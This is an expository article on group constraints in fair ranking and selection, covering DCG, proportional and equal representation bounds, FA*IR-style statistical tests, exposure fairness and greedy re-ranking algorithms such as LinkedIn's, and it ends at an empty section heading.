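# Group constraints in fair ranking and selection, and their relation to threshold measures of representation in generated text

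## Why the top of a list can misrepresent groups

Fair ranking and selection is a branch of computer science that studies systems which show a few items out of many. For example, a search engine puts ten pages on its first screen, recruiting software forwards twenty applications out of two thousand, and a summarizer keeps five posts from a long thread. An *item* is anything such a system can rank or select, such as a document, image, post or job candidate. A *group* is the set of items that share an attribute value, such as gender, dialect or political leaning. The items shown can have a very different group make-up from the full pool, and researchers study how to detect and prevent this. L. Elisa Celis, Nisheeth Vishnoi and their co-authors treat prevention as the optimization problem of finding the best list or subset whose group counts stay within stated bounds. Researchers who work on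 machine-written text instead measure the finished text.

### Scores and positions

Most of these systems give each item a score that estimates how relevant a page is to the query or how well a candidate fits the job, then sort the items by score. The list's *utility* is its value measured by those scores, without considering fairness. The first k positions of the list are a *prefix*, or the top k.

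An item's position matters because people do not read all parts of a list equally. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026), a paper on fair ranking, uses a reader model common in this literature, in which the chance that a user examines an item depends only on its position, decreases down the list, and is zero past some cutoff. Field data roughly fit this model. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found that users of a platform for short-term jobs were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark a recommendation as a favorite at position 16 than at position 1. However, the order was not randomized, so part of the drop may be because better recommendations were placed higher.

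*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) offers a rival explanation of why people favor the top. In its model, users justifiably treat rank as information about relevance. An item that moves down loses credibility under this explanation and attention under the other.

The usual way to turn this into a number is *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG), which Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, developed for evaluating search engines (IR is information retrieval). DCG adds up the scores of the items in a list after shrinking each score according to its position. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, use a form which, with logarithms to base 2, reads

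$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{a_j}{\log_2(j+1)}$$

where $a_j$ is the score of the item in position $j$ and $n$ is the length of the list. Järvelin and Kekäläinen originally divided by the logarithm of the rank itself and left position 1 alone, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. They wanted a gentle discount, because dividing by the rank would write off late positions too fast for readers who persist. In their version a document at rank 1,024 still keeps a tenth of its value.

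Suppose there are three candidates. A is a man with a score of 3, B is a man with a score of 2, and C is a woman with a score of 1.9.

| Position | Discount | Order A, B, C | Order A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 1.262 | 1.199 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| DCG | | 5.212 | 5.199 |

Sorting by score gives a total that is higher by 0.013, about a quarter of one percent, but it puts only men in the top two. Order affects the total (with C first and A last it falls to 4.66), but the formula has no term for groups. The effect grows with the pool. If fifty men all score 0.81 and fifty women all score 0.80, sorting fills the first fifty positions with men, even though it never uses gender.

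### Women in image search results

This literature usually starts from *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015), which compared the share of women in Google's image results for an occupation with the share of women in that occupation according to US labor statistics. In late July 2013, the researchers downloaded the top 100 images for each of 96 occupations. Three paid online workers labeled the gender of the people in every image, and the majority label was used. The researchers then dropped occupations whose images were ambiguous (silhouettes of firefighters), mixed workers with clients (hairdressers) or showed few people (most results for "dishwasher" were of the machine), leaving 45 for the comparison.

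Women were 11% of the people in the top 100 images for "CEO" but 27% of the occupation, according to the University of Washington press release *Who's a CEO?* (2015). For authors, women were 25% of the people in the images and 56% of the occupation. Women were overrepresented among telemarketers, at 64% of the people in the images and 50% of the occupation. These are the extremes, and for nearly half of the occupations the two percentages were within five points of each other. Overall, Kay and colleagues' statistical model predicts about 45% women in the images for an occupation that is half female (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%). They also found weak evidence (p = 0.06) that the results exaggerate stereotypes, meaning that male-dominated jobs look even more male in the images than they are.

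Five years later the Pew Research Center repeated the comparison on 105 jobs, using a machine-vision classifier instead of human labelers. *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Lam, Broderick and colleagues, 2018) reported that women were 40% of the people in the images and 46% of the workers. The figures for chief executives had hardly changed: women were 10% of those pictured and 28% of those employed. However, the Pew results do not support the idea that image searches exaggerate stereotypes. In 38% of the jobs, at least four fifths of the workers were of one gender, but only 21% of the searches were that lopsided. Women were 9% of the plumbers in the images and 2% of the plumbers at work.

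Pew also found that, averaged over the jobs, the first woman appeared at position 3.7 and the first man at position 2.0. Some of this gap is expected because a smaller group tends to appear later even in a shuffled list. A group with a fifth of the images will, on average, first appear around position five. The averages therefore do not prove that Google's ordering worked against women, but they do describe what a viewer sees first. The results for "head cook" slightly overrepresented women overall but had no woman in the first four positions.

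Whether any of this matters depends on how it affects viewers' beliefs. Kay and colleagues asked online participants what percentage of the people in an occupation are women, waited two weeks, showed them a small page of image results whose gender mix the researchers had manipulated, and asked again. Participants' later estimates depended mostly on their earlier ones, which had a regression weight of 0.80, compared with 0.07 for the share of women on the page. The paper describes the page's effect as about 7% of the later opinion, which is easy to misread. It means that going from an all-male page to an all-female page would raise the estimate by seven percentage points on average, and going from 11% women to 27% would raise it by about one. Participants saw the page only once and answered straight afterwards. The researchers think the effects of repeated exposure might add up, but they did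 not test this.

More lopsided search pages seem to have larger effects on what people believe. *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2026) reports two experiments, with 1,388 respondents in total, that used search pages showing fewer women or nonwhite politicians than Google usually does. Respondents who saw these pages underestimated those groups' share of political office by roughly 10 points. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) suggests that there may be a feedback loop, in which gender bias in search output reflects a society's inequality and leads people who see it to think and act in ways that reinforce that inequality. According to *Perceptions in Pixels*, most of this research relies on queries that researchers picked by hand, mainly occupations,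 so the CEO figure doesn't show what a typical search returns.

### Proportional and equal representation

Whether 11% is too low depends on the standard, and two are common. Under *proportional representation*, each group's share of the output equals its share of the pool, while under *equal representation*, all groups have equal shares of the output. If a recruiter picks eight people from 200 applicants, 50 of whom are women, proportional representation requires two women and equal representation requires four. The two standards agree only when the groups are equally large in the pool.

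This conflict also occurs in real search results. Rohrbach and colleagues searched Google for national parliaments from 56 countries and counted the faces in the image results. For lower or single chambers, women made up 29.2% of the people shown, slightly above their 26.7% average share of parliamentary seats worldwide. The results did well by the proportional standard but fell far short of the equal one.

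*Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization* (Celis, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual reason for each standard: proportional representation keeps the output from distorting the facts, while equal representation may help undo the effects of past bias. Kay and colleagues describe much the same options for image search without choosing between them. Experiments have found drawbacks to the equal standard. In *Finding the white male* (2024), an earlier version of the parliament study, people who saw gender-balanced results slightly overestimated women's share of seats. Kay's participants gave higher quality ratings to pages that fit the stereotype of the job. A defender of balance can answer that these expectations are what needs to change. Because this disagreement is about the purpose of a results page, more data on search results will not settle it.

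The image-search study compares pictures with the workforce, but a search engine can only draw on the pool of pictures available to it. If women appeared in 11% of all the CEO pictures on the web, a page with 11 women out of 100 people would match the pool and still fall well below the workforce figure of 27%. Kay and colleagues did not try to establish whether the gap came from Google's ranking or from the pictures available on the web. A rule that makes the output match the pool's proportions reproduces any skew in the pool. Equal representation avoids that problem, provided the pool has enough items from every group.

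### Variety is a different property

Search engines vary their results, so that a query for "jaguar" brings up both the car and the animal, but varied results can still leave out a group. Four results for "doctor" might show a man in an operating theater, a man at a desk, a man in a field hospital and a man on a bicycle. The images have little in common, but none shows a woman. Results can also be balanced by gender and still look nearly identical, as when two women and two men all wear white coats against the same gray studio wall. Celis, Keswani and colleagues illustrate the difference with rows of photographs: one is visually varied but skewed by gender and race, another is balanced but has little visual variety, and the last is both varied and balanced.

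Adding a bonus for variety to the scores does not reliably help either. Suppose every picture of a man scores 3, every picture of a woman scores 2, and a picture can earn up to half a point for being unlike those above it. The most novel picture of a woman reaches 2.5 and still ranks below the least novel picture of a man. A larger bonus could close the gap in scores, but the right size would differ from query to query because the gap does. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi give this as their reason for leaving the scores alone and restricting which rankings the system may produce.

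### Rankings, sets and texts

A group has a single share of an unordered *set*, such as a shortlist or a collage of images, but a *ranking* is ordered, so the group has a separate share of the top 1, the top 2 and every longer prefix. A fair set can therefore be ranked unfairly. For example, four women and four men are balanced as a set, but if the men come first, a reader who stops halfway sees no women.

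Groups are harder to count in a written text than in a list. An *extractive* summary consists of items copied from the source, so one can still count the groups directly. An *abstractive* summary uses new words, and a sentence such as "many users disliked the redesign" may draw on fifty posts or on one. Before anyone can compute a group's share of the summary, someone has to decide which group each sentence represents, a step called *attribution*.

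Text can also misrepresent people in ways that counting them would not detect. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT write tens of thousands of resumes for 54 occupations under women's and men's names. They chose equal numbers of each, but the women in the resumes were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

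### Constraints and measures

A *group constraint* is a lower or upper bound on how many items of a group may appear in a prefix or a set. Someone sets the bound in advance, and the algorithm looks for the best output that satisfies it. Celis, Keswani and colleagues take the quotas as an input, one number per group, so the same algorithm can pick two women and six men from the 200 applicants, or four of each. In a ranking, the bounds can apply to every prefix. With the three candidates above, the rule "at least one woman in the top two" excludes the order A, B, C. The best remaining order is A, C, B, whose utility is 0.013 lower.

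A *measure* is applied after the system has produced its output. A simple example is the *representation ratio*, a group's share of the output divided by its share of the source. If the workforce is used as the source, the ratio for women in the CEO search is 11% divided by 27%, or 0.41. Many studies set a *threshold*, often 0.8, as the lowest ratio that counts as fair, which here would require 22 women among 100 people. Research on generated text uses such thresholds to report how often a system's outputs fall below them, for instance as a Binary Unfair Rate.

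Applying a constraint requires more than measuring does, because the user must control the system and have a group label for each item before selection starts. Kay's team could measure the results of Google's ranking without controlling it. But measuring a list does not change it. In the order A, B, C, where C is the only woman, women are a third of the pool but absent from the top two. Their ratio there is zero, and C stays in third place after it is measured.

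## How group proportions are written as constraints on a ranking

A rule such as "at least one woman in the top two" needs a precise form before an algorithm can use it. In *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, Celis and colleagues represent a ranking as a table of zeros and ones and write such rules as limits on certain sums over the table. There are $m$ items and $n$ positions, and $m$ is usually much larger than $n$.

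The table is the *assignment matrix* $x$. It has one row per item and one column per position, and the entry $x_{ij}$ is 1 if item $i$ sits in position $j$ and 0 otherwise. Every column contains exactly one 1, because each position holds one item. Every row contains at most one, because an item can appear only once. A second table of the same shape, $W$, holds the values: $W_{ij}$ is what item $i$ adds to the utility if it sits in position $j$. Under DCG, $W_{ij}$ is the item's score divided by $\log_2(j+1)$. The best ranking is then the $x$ that solves

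$$\max_x \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{k\ell} \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{k}\,\sum_{i \in P_\ell} x_{ij} \;\le\; U_{k\ell} \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } \ell.$$

Here $P_\ell$ is the set of items in group $\ell$. The double sum runs over the first $k$ columns and the group's rows, so it counts the group's items in the top $k$. $L_{k\ell}$ and $U_{k\ell}$ are the lowest and highest counts allowed. Groups may overlap, so a picture of an elderly woman can count towards two groups. Overlap can make the problem much harder to solve.

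In the earlier example, the matrix for the order A, C, B has ones for A in position 1, C in position 2 and B in position 3. The matching entries of $W$ add up to the order's DCG, 5.199. The rule about the top two sets $L = 1$ for women at $k = 2$. Since C is the only woman, C's row must have its 1 in one of the first two columns.

Celis and colleagues also assume that $W$ behaves like DCG, in that an item is never worth more in a lower position, and placing the better of two items higher never reduces their total value. So if two items belong to exactly the same groups, the best ranking keeps the higher-scoring one ahead, and the bounds affect only how the groups interleave.

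### Where the numbers come from

Celis and colleagues take $L$ and $U$ as inputs because fairness can mean different things in different contexts, and they leave the user to define it. By changing the values of $L$ and $U$, the same formulation can express proportional representation, equal representation, the four-fifths rule, or a rule that a search for "jaguar" must show at least two cars and two animals. However, an algorithm can guarantee only that the output meets the bounds, not that the bounds are fair.

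A group's target share can come from a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment, according to *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019), which describes the system behind LinkedIn's candidate search for recruiters. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) gives two real examples. US federal agencies had a goal of 12% for workers with disabilities, and Spain requires that women be at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts. But such a percentage does not specify how many members of each group should be in the top three. For ten positions and two groups, the lower and upper bounds $L$ and $U$ contain 40 numbers.

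### Rounding

Geyik and colleagues turn a target share $p$ into bounds by multiplying it by the length of the prefix and rounding both ways:

$$L_k = \lfloor p\,k \rfloor, \qquad U_k = \lceil p\,k \rceil,$$

where $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ rounds down and $\lceil\;\rceil$ rounds up. For proportional representation, $p$ is the group's share of the pool. For equal representation, $p$ is 1 divided by the number of groups. If women are 30% of the applicants and men the other 70%, the bounds on the number of women in the top ten are as follows.

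| Top k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, lowest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Proportional, highest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal, lowest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Equal, highest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Without rounding, no ranking could comply, since 30% of four positions is 1.2 women. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues), which uses such bounds when merging several rankings into one, makes the same point about half of three items. Rounding the lower bounds up would also make compliance impossible, because the top position would have to hold both a woman and a man.

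Rounding down affects small groups most. A group with a 30% share has no guaranteed place until position 4, and a group with a 9% share has none in the top ten, because 0.9 rounds down to zero. A system could therefore leave the smaller group off every ten-item page without violating a bound.

With two groups that do not overlap, a lower bound on one is equivalent to an upper bound on the other, so "at least $\lfloor 0.3k \rfloor$ women" and "at most $\lceil 0.7k \rceil$ men" exclude the same rankings. With three or more groups, the two kinds of bound are no longer equivalent, and Geyik and colleagues consider the lower bound more important for fairness because it guarantees a minimum. When LinkedIn tested a re-ranking method based on these bounds in live searches, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no statistically significant change in the business metrics.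 The company then rolled the method out to all users of its recruiting product.

Some bounds are impossible to meet. Aledo and colleagues note that when each candidate belongs to exactly one group, the groups' lower shares must add up to no more than 100% and their upper shares to at least 100%. They also note that a ranking of the whole pool must end at the pool's own proportions. Equal representation therefore fails at some depth whenever the groups' sizes differ by more than one. In a pool of 30 women and 70 men, the bounds can hold through position 61, but the top 62 would need 31 women.

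### Bounds on every prefix

A list of ten with seven men followed by three women is exactly 30% women, so it meets the proportional bound for the whole set. But it violates the prefix bounds, which require a woman in the top four, because the first woman appears at position 8. The list falls short at every prefix from the top 4 to the top 8.

Together, the proportional bounds in the table put the first woman between positions 1 and 4, the second between positions 4 and 7, and the third between positions 7 and 10. Readers therefore see roughly the right mix wherever they stop.

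Another approach limits the number of items from each group on each page of results separately. Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, place their constraints on such blocks of positions. This suits a site where people look at one page at a time, but it doesn't control the order within a page, and it is nearly useless when the blocks are small. Aledo and colleagues point out that if each block holds one item, 50% bounds round to a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, so one group could take the entire upper part of the list.

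Prefix bounds are strict, however. There are 120 ways to place three women in ten positions, and only 56 of them satisfy the proportional bounds at every prefix (88 if the upper bounds on women are dropped). An unbiased random shuffle of these ten people would therefore violate the proportional bounds more often than not. This is a serious objection if a violation is supposed to be evidence that the ranking was unfair, but not if the aim is to control what readers see.

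### Testing against a fair random draw

FA\*IR, the method of Zehlike and colleagues, allows for this kind of chance variation. It takes one group, a minimum share $p$ and a significance level $\alpha$, and compares the ranking with one in which a weighted coin decides at each position whether the next item comes from the group, with probability $p$. For a prefix of length $k$ with $y$ members of the group, the probability that the coin produces $y$ or fewer is

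$$F(y; k, p) = \sum_{j=0}^{y} \binom{k}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{k-j}.$$

The prefix passes if this probability is greater than $\alpha$. A ranking passes if all its prefixes do.

With $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a top six without women passes because its probability, $0.7^6 = 0.118$, is above $\alpha$. A top seven without women has probability $0.7^7 = 0.082$ and fails, so FA\*IR requires one woman in the top seven. One woman is also enough in the top ten, where the probability of one or none is 0.149. The rounded bounds require three women in the top ten. Of the 120 ways to place three women in the top ten, FA\*IR rejects only the one with them in positions 8 to 10.

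Testing many prefixes gives a fair ranking many chances to fail. In the top ten, the requirement rises only once, and a coin-toss ranking fails 8.2% of the time, which is below the intended 10%. At position 12 the requirement rises to two women, and the failure rate reaches 12.4%. Zehlike and colleagues therefore compute a stricter level for the individual tests to bring the overall rate back to $\alpha$. For a ranking of 100 positions with $p = 0.3$, this level is 0.022 instead of 0.1.

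The result is again a list of minimum counts, which can serve as the $L$ column for a single group when there are no upper bounds. Zehlike and colleagues present this as filling a gap left by Celis and colleagues, who do not say how to construct the bounds.

The coin toss also relies on an assumption about scores. According to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), FA\*IR treats differences in score between groups as an artifact of the groups' different circumstances, and neither FA\*IR nor the LinkedIn method includes a notion of merit in its constraints. Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm cannot determine whether a group ranks low for good reasons, and they expect the user to know this.

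A coin also has no memory, whereas a pool of applicants runs out. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA\*IR*, replace the coin with a random shuffle of the actual pool. If the pool has $N$ people, $M$ of them from the group, the probability of $y$ or fewer in the top $k$ is

$$F_k(y) = \sum_{j=0}^{y} \frac{\binom{M}{j}\binom{N-M}{k-j}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

This is the *hypergeometric* distribution, whereas FA\*IR uses the *binomial*. Suppose a recruiter ranks 20 applicants, 6 of them women, and looks at the top ten. The probability of no women is $1{,}001/184{,}756 = 0.005$, and of exactly one, $12{,}012/184{,}756 = 0.065$. The total is 0.070, which is below 0.1, so hyperFA\*IR requires at least two women, while FA\*IR requires only one, as before.

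| Fewest women in the top k | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded proportional bound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| FA\*IR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| hyperFA\*IR, 6 women among 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

(Both tests use 0.1 at every prefix here. Correcting for the ten tests does not change either requirement at position 10.)

The shuffle gives the stricter test because the proportions in half of a small pool can't differ as much from those of the whole pool as the results of ten coin tosses can differ from 30%. With 30 women among 100 applicants, a shuffle puts at most one woman in the top ten with probability 0.136, and both methods require one. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues recommend the shuffle test when the list takes up a large part of the pool (the two distributions start to diverge at about a tenth) or when the group is small. The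 coin-toss test is good enough for the first page of a web search.

The hypergeometric test also detects unfairness at the bottom of a ranking. When a cohort of university students was ranked by grades, every woman had appeared by about 70% of the way down, which left only men in the rest of the list. The hypergeometric test flagged this ranking, but the binomial test did not. If the target share differs from the pool's share, the test weights the draw. For example, to start at 50% women from a pool that is 30% women, each woman gets 2.33 times the weight of a man. The expected share of women then falls towards 30% further down the ranking.

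### Exposure on average

All of these rules count people, and a count for the top four is the same whether the woman is first or fourth. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, constrain attention instead. Their system draws a ranking at random each time, and $\mathbf{P}_{ij}$ is the probability that item $i$ lands in position $j$. The matrix $\mathbf{P}$ resembles the assignment matrix $x$, except that its entries can be fractions. An item's *exposure* is

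$$\mathrm{Exposure}(i) = \sum_{j} \mathbf{P}_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the share of users who examine position $j$. In their simplest constraint, the average exposure per item must be equal across groups.

Singh and Joachims give an example with three men, who score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women, who score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by score puts the men first. With the DCG discount as $v_j$, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, which is 45% less (the paper reports 30%, which is closer to the absolute difference of 0.32). In an experiment with almost the same scores, equalizing exposure lowered the DCG by only 0.4%. But the constraint doesn't depend on scores, so it would have produced the same ranking if the women had scored close to zero, and would have reduced the DCG far more. Singh and Joachims therefore also offer a version in which a group's exposure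 is proportional to its average score.

Prefix bounds and equal exposure do not imply each other. A ranking with women in positions 4, 7 and 10 satisfies every proportional bound in the first table, yet the women's average exposure is 0.35 and the men's is 0.50. If a system tosses a fair coin to decide whether to show three men followed by three women or the reverse, the two groups have equal average exposure, but every user sees a top three of only men or only women.

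This can happen because Singh and Joachims guarantee their constraints only *in expectation*, meaning on average over the random rankings. Gorantla and colleagues warn that when a group's count in the top $k$ is right only on average, single rankings typically miss the target by around $\sqrt{k}$. For ten positions that is about three, the full number due to a group with a 30% share. They add that in hiring, the law may require every list to be fair. A guarantee on average suits a job candidate who appears in thousands of searches, but a person who runs one search needs it to hold for the one list they see.

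### Equal scores, unequal chances

Celis and colleagues acknowledge the objection that, under their approach, two items with the same score can have very different chances of appearing near the top if they belong to different groups. They are satisfied with this trade-off for the documents and web pages they rank, but say that ranking people may need further thought because individuals' chances would then depend partly on their group and not only on their value.

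The reply is reasonable up to a point, and Singh and Joachims similarly distinguish books in a library from candidates for a job. But the ranking of many pages also affects people. Singh and Joachims list a writer's chance of being read and an Airbnb host's ability to rent out a property among the things that depend on rank. LinkedIn also applies prefix bounds to rankings of people.

How much the objection matters depends on the bounds and the scores. Suppose 30 women and 70 men have the same distribution of scores and ten places are available. Proportional representation takes the best three women and the best seven men, the top tenth of each group, so the cutoff score is about the same for both. Equal representation takes five from each group, the top 17% of the women and the top 7% of the men. A woman who outscores 85% of the pool then gets in ahead of a man who outscores 90% of it. If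 the groups' scores differ, proportional bounds create such cases too, and the argument depends on whether the difference is real or, as FA\*IR assumes, a product of circumstances.

These constraints can also lower some members of a group much more than others. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) gives an example with four men and four women, in which each gender must fill at least half the places, rounded down, in the top three and every longer prefix. The valid ranking closest to the order of scores moves the third-best man down one place and the fourth-best man down two. The two best men lose no places, but the fourth, with a score of 0.73, ends up behind a woman with 0.64.

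To remedy this, García-Soriano and Bonchi draw a ranking at random from several that all satisfy the group bounds. In their example, each of the four men then loses 0.75 of a place on average, and nobody loses an average of two. They suggest publishing the probabilities so that candidates can check them. Gorantla and colleagues also draw rankings at random, but let the user set a minimum probability that a given person appears on a given page. Every ranking drawn satisfies the group bounds, and in their simulations utility was at most 6% lower than with earlier methods.

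Randomness also helps with a problem that exists without any group constraint. As Gorantla and colleagues point out, a fixed order always puts one of two candidates below the other, however small the gap in their scores. But a lottery can't remove the losses that the group bounds cause. In the eight-person example, the men lose at least three places between them in every valid ranking, and the lottery only changes which men lose them.

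## Algorithms that find the best ranking within the constraints

A recruiter who wants an ordered list of 20 people from 2,000 applicants has about $10^{66}$ lists to choose from, far too many to check one by one. Without group constraints, sorting by score gives the list with the highest utility. With constraints, the difficulty depends mostly on how the groups overlap. Fast algorithms find the exact best ranking if each item belongs to at most one group, but if items can belong to three groups, even determining whether any ranking meets the bounds can be intractable.

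### Why better items belong higher

The exact algorithms of Celis and colleagues rely on the assumption that the table of values $W$ behaves like DCG, which consists of two conditions. The table is *monotone* if a better item is worth at least as much as a worse one in the same position, and if no item gains value by moving down. It satisfies the *Monge condition*, named after the mathematician Gaspard Monge, if

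$$W_{i_1 j_1} + W_{i_2 j_2} \;\ge\; W_{i_1 j_2} + W_{i_2 j_1}$$

whenever item $i_1$ is better than item $i_2$ and position $j_1$ is above position $j_2$. The left side is the value of the two items with the better one on top, and the right side is their value the other way round.

DCG multiplies an item's score $a_i$ by a discount $f(j) = 1/\log_2(j+1)$, so it is clearly monotone. For the Monge condition, subtracting the right side from the left gives

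$$(a_{i_1} - a_{i_2})\,(f(j_1) - f(j_2)).$$

Neither factor can be negative, because the better item has the higher score and the higher position has the larger discount. For two candidates with scores of 0.95 and 0.82 in the top two positions, putting the better one first raises the total by 0.13 × 0.369 = 0.048.

Any measure that multiplies a score by a discount of this kind passes the same test. The conditions can fail if positions differ in more than prominence. For example, the third slot on a page might show a picture, which suits some items more than others.

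The two conditions shrink the search because they guarantee that at least one best ranking takes each group's items in descending order of score, without skipping any. Suppose group A has five candidates, with scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and group B has three, with 0.82, 0.75 and 0.70. There are 20,160 ways to fill six positions from these eight candidates. Once the order within each group is fixed, only 41 patterns of As and Bs remain.

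### A greedy algorithm for disjoint groups

Groups are *disjoint* if no item belongs to two of them. For disjoint groups with only upper bounds, Celis and colleagues prove that a *greedy* method, which fills one position at a time and never revises a choice, is optimal.

1. Put each group's items in order of score and set every group's count to zero.
2. At the next position $k$, consider the best unused item of each group, leaving out any group whose count has already reached its upper bound for the top $k$.
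3. Place the highest-scoring of these items and add one to its group's count.
4. Continue until the list is full. If step 2 leaves no item to place, report that no ranking meets the bounds.

The table shows the results for the eight candidates without bounds, with equal representation (at most $\lceil k/2 \rceil$ from each group in the top $k$), and with proportional representation (at most $\lceil 5k/8 \rceil$ from A and $\lceil 3k/8 \rceil$ from B).

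| Position | No bounds | Equal | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.95 | A 0.95 | A 0.95 |
| 2 | A 0.93 | B 0.82 | A 0.93 |
| 3 | A 0.90 | A 0.93 | B 0.82 |
| 4 | A 0.85 | B 0.75 | A 0.90 |
| 5 | B 0.82 | A 0.90 | A 0.85 |
| 6 | A 0.80 | B 0.70 | B 0.75 |
| Count from A and B | 5 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| DCG | 2.96 | 2.85 | 2.93 |

The equal bounds allow A only one place in the top two, and it takes that place at position 1. The algorithm therefore skips three A candidates with higher scores and puts the B candidate with a score of 0.82 in position 2. Equal representation lowers the DCG by 3.5%, and proportional representation lowers it by 0.8%. Without bounds, B gets one place in six although it makes up three eighths of the pool.

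The algorithm runs in $O(np + m)$ time for $n$ positions, $p$ groups and $m$ items. If the items arrive sorted by score, it goes through them once to build the group lists and then compares at most $p$ candidates at each position. For 20 positions, two groups and 2,000 applicants, that is about 2,040 steps.

The algorithm also reports failure only when no ranking can fill every position within the bounds. It gets stuck at position $k$ only if every group has either reached its bound or run out of items, in which case no ranking could place more than the $k-1$ items already placed. For example, with equal bounds and eight positions, it stops after filling seven, because B has no items left and A already has its maximum of four.

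A swap argument proves that the greedy ranking is optimal. Consider an optimal ranking that keeps each group in order of score, and let $k$ be the highest position where it differs from the greedy ranking. Let X be the greedy ranking's item at that position and Y the optimal ranking's. The two rankings agree above position $k$, so the greedy algorithm could also have chosen Y, and X must score at least as high. If X appears further down the optimal ranking, the Monge condition ensures that swapping X and Y does not reduce the value.

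The swap does not break a bound either. X's group gains one item in the prefixes between the two positions. X was the group's best unused item, so no other member of the group appears between those positions, and the new count is the one the greedy algorithm already accepted at position $k$. If X does not appear in the optimal ranking, putting it in Y's place works for the same reasons. Each change makes the two rankings agree for at least one more position, until they are identical.

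This argument holds only if the constraints are upper bounds. The swap also removes Y from the prefixes between the two positions, so if Y's group has a lower bound, those prefixes may no longer meet it. Lower bounds aren't a problem when two groups cover the whole pool, because a lower bound on one group is an upper bound on the other. With three or more groups, the greedy algorithm needs an extra rule to handle lower bounds.

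### The shortcuts that LinkedIn tested

LinkedIn's candidate search has to handle lower bounds within the time a recruiter will wait for results. Geyik and colleagues designed four algorithms for this. The simplest, DetGreedy, adds a rule to the greedy algorithm that gives the next place to a group about to fall below its lower bound. If several groups are about to fall short, the one with the best next candidate gets the place. With two groups, the rule changes nothing, because whenever one group is about to fall short, the other has reached its upper bound. In this case, DetGreedy produces the same optimal ranking as the algorithm of Celis and colleagues.

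Geyik and colleagues prove that DetGreedy always meets the lower bounds with up to three groups, but it can fail with four. Suppose the target shares are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and each small group has one of the two best candidates. DetGreedy puts these two candidates first, which the bounds allow. The top three must then include at least one candidate from each large group, since 40% of three is 1.2, rounded down to one. Only one position is left for the two of them.

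Two of the other algorithms, DetCons and DetRelaxed, look ahead to later positions. When no group is about to fall short, DetCons gives the place to the group that will soonest need another one to meet its lower bound. Suppose three groups have target shares of 55%, 30% and 15%, and have five, three and one candidates in the top nine. The largest group will need a sixth place by position 11, while the smallest won't need a second until position 14, so DetCons gives position 10 to the largest. DetRelaxed works the same way but rounds these deadlines up to whole positions and breaks ties by score.

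DetConstSort moves down the list, and whenever a group's lower bound increases, it adds that group's next candidate at the end. It then moves the candidate up past lower-scoring ones, as long as this doesn't push any of them below the last position that satisfies their group's bound. For the eight candidates with proportional targets, this gives the same order as the greedy algorithm.

The researchers compared the four in simulations with two to ten groups, using a million ranking tasks for each number of groups. DetGreedy violated the lower bounds more often as the number of groups grew, but it kept the most utility. The other three never violated them, although only DetConstSort is proven never to.

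LinkedIn rolled out DetGreedy, partly because it was simple to implement and gender has few values. The target for each search is the gender mix of all members who match the recruiter's criteria. The system scores candidates in two stages and re-ranks after each, so the second stage starts from a representative list. The live test lasted three weeks in 2018 and involved hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw re-ranked results. With re-ranking, 95% of searches met the lower bounds throughout the list, compared with 33% without it. The proof for up to three groups assumes that no group runs out of candidates, which may explain why the other 5% missed the bounds.

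Geyik and colleagues also measured *skew*, the logarithm of a group's share of the results divided by its target share. For the worse-off gender in the top 100, skew averaged −0.259 without re-ranking and −0.011 with it. They define skew with natural logarithms, so these averages correspond to about 77% and 99% of the target share. However, their worked example uses base 10. If the averages do too, the 77% would be 55%, but re-ranking would still almost close the gap.

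Since the algorithm enforces the bounds, better representation mainly confirms that the system worked. The effect on recruiters was less predictable, but the numbers of messages they sent and positive replies they received differed by no more than 1% between the two halves of the test. This is good evidence that recruiters found the re-ranked candidates no less useful, although it does not show whom they hired.

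### Lower and upper bounds as a flow problem

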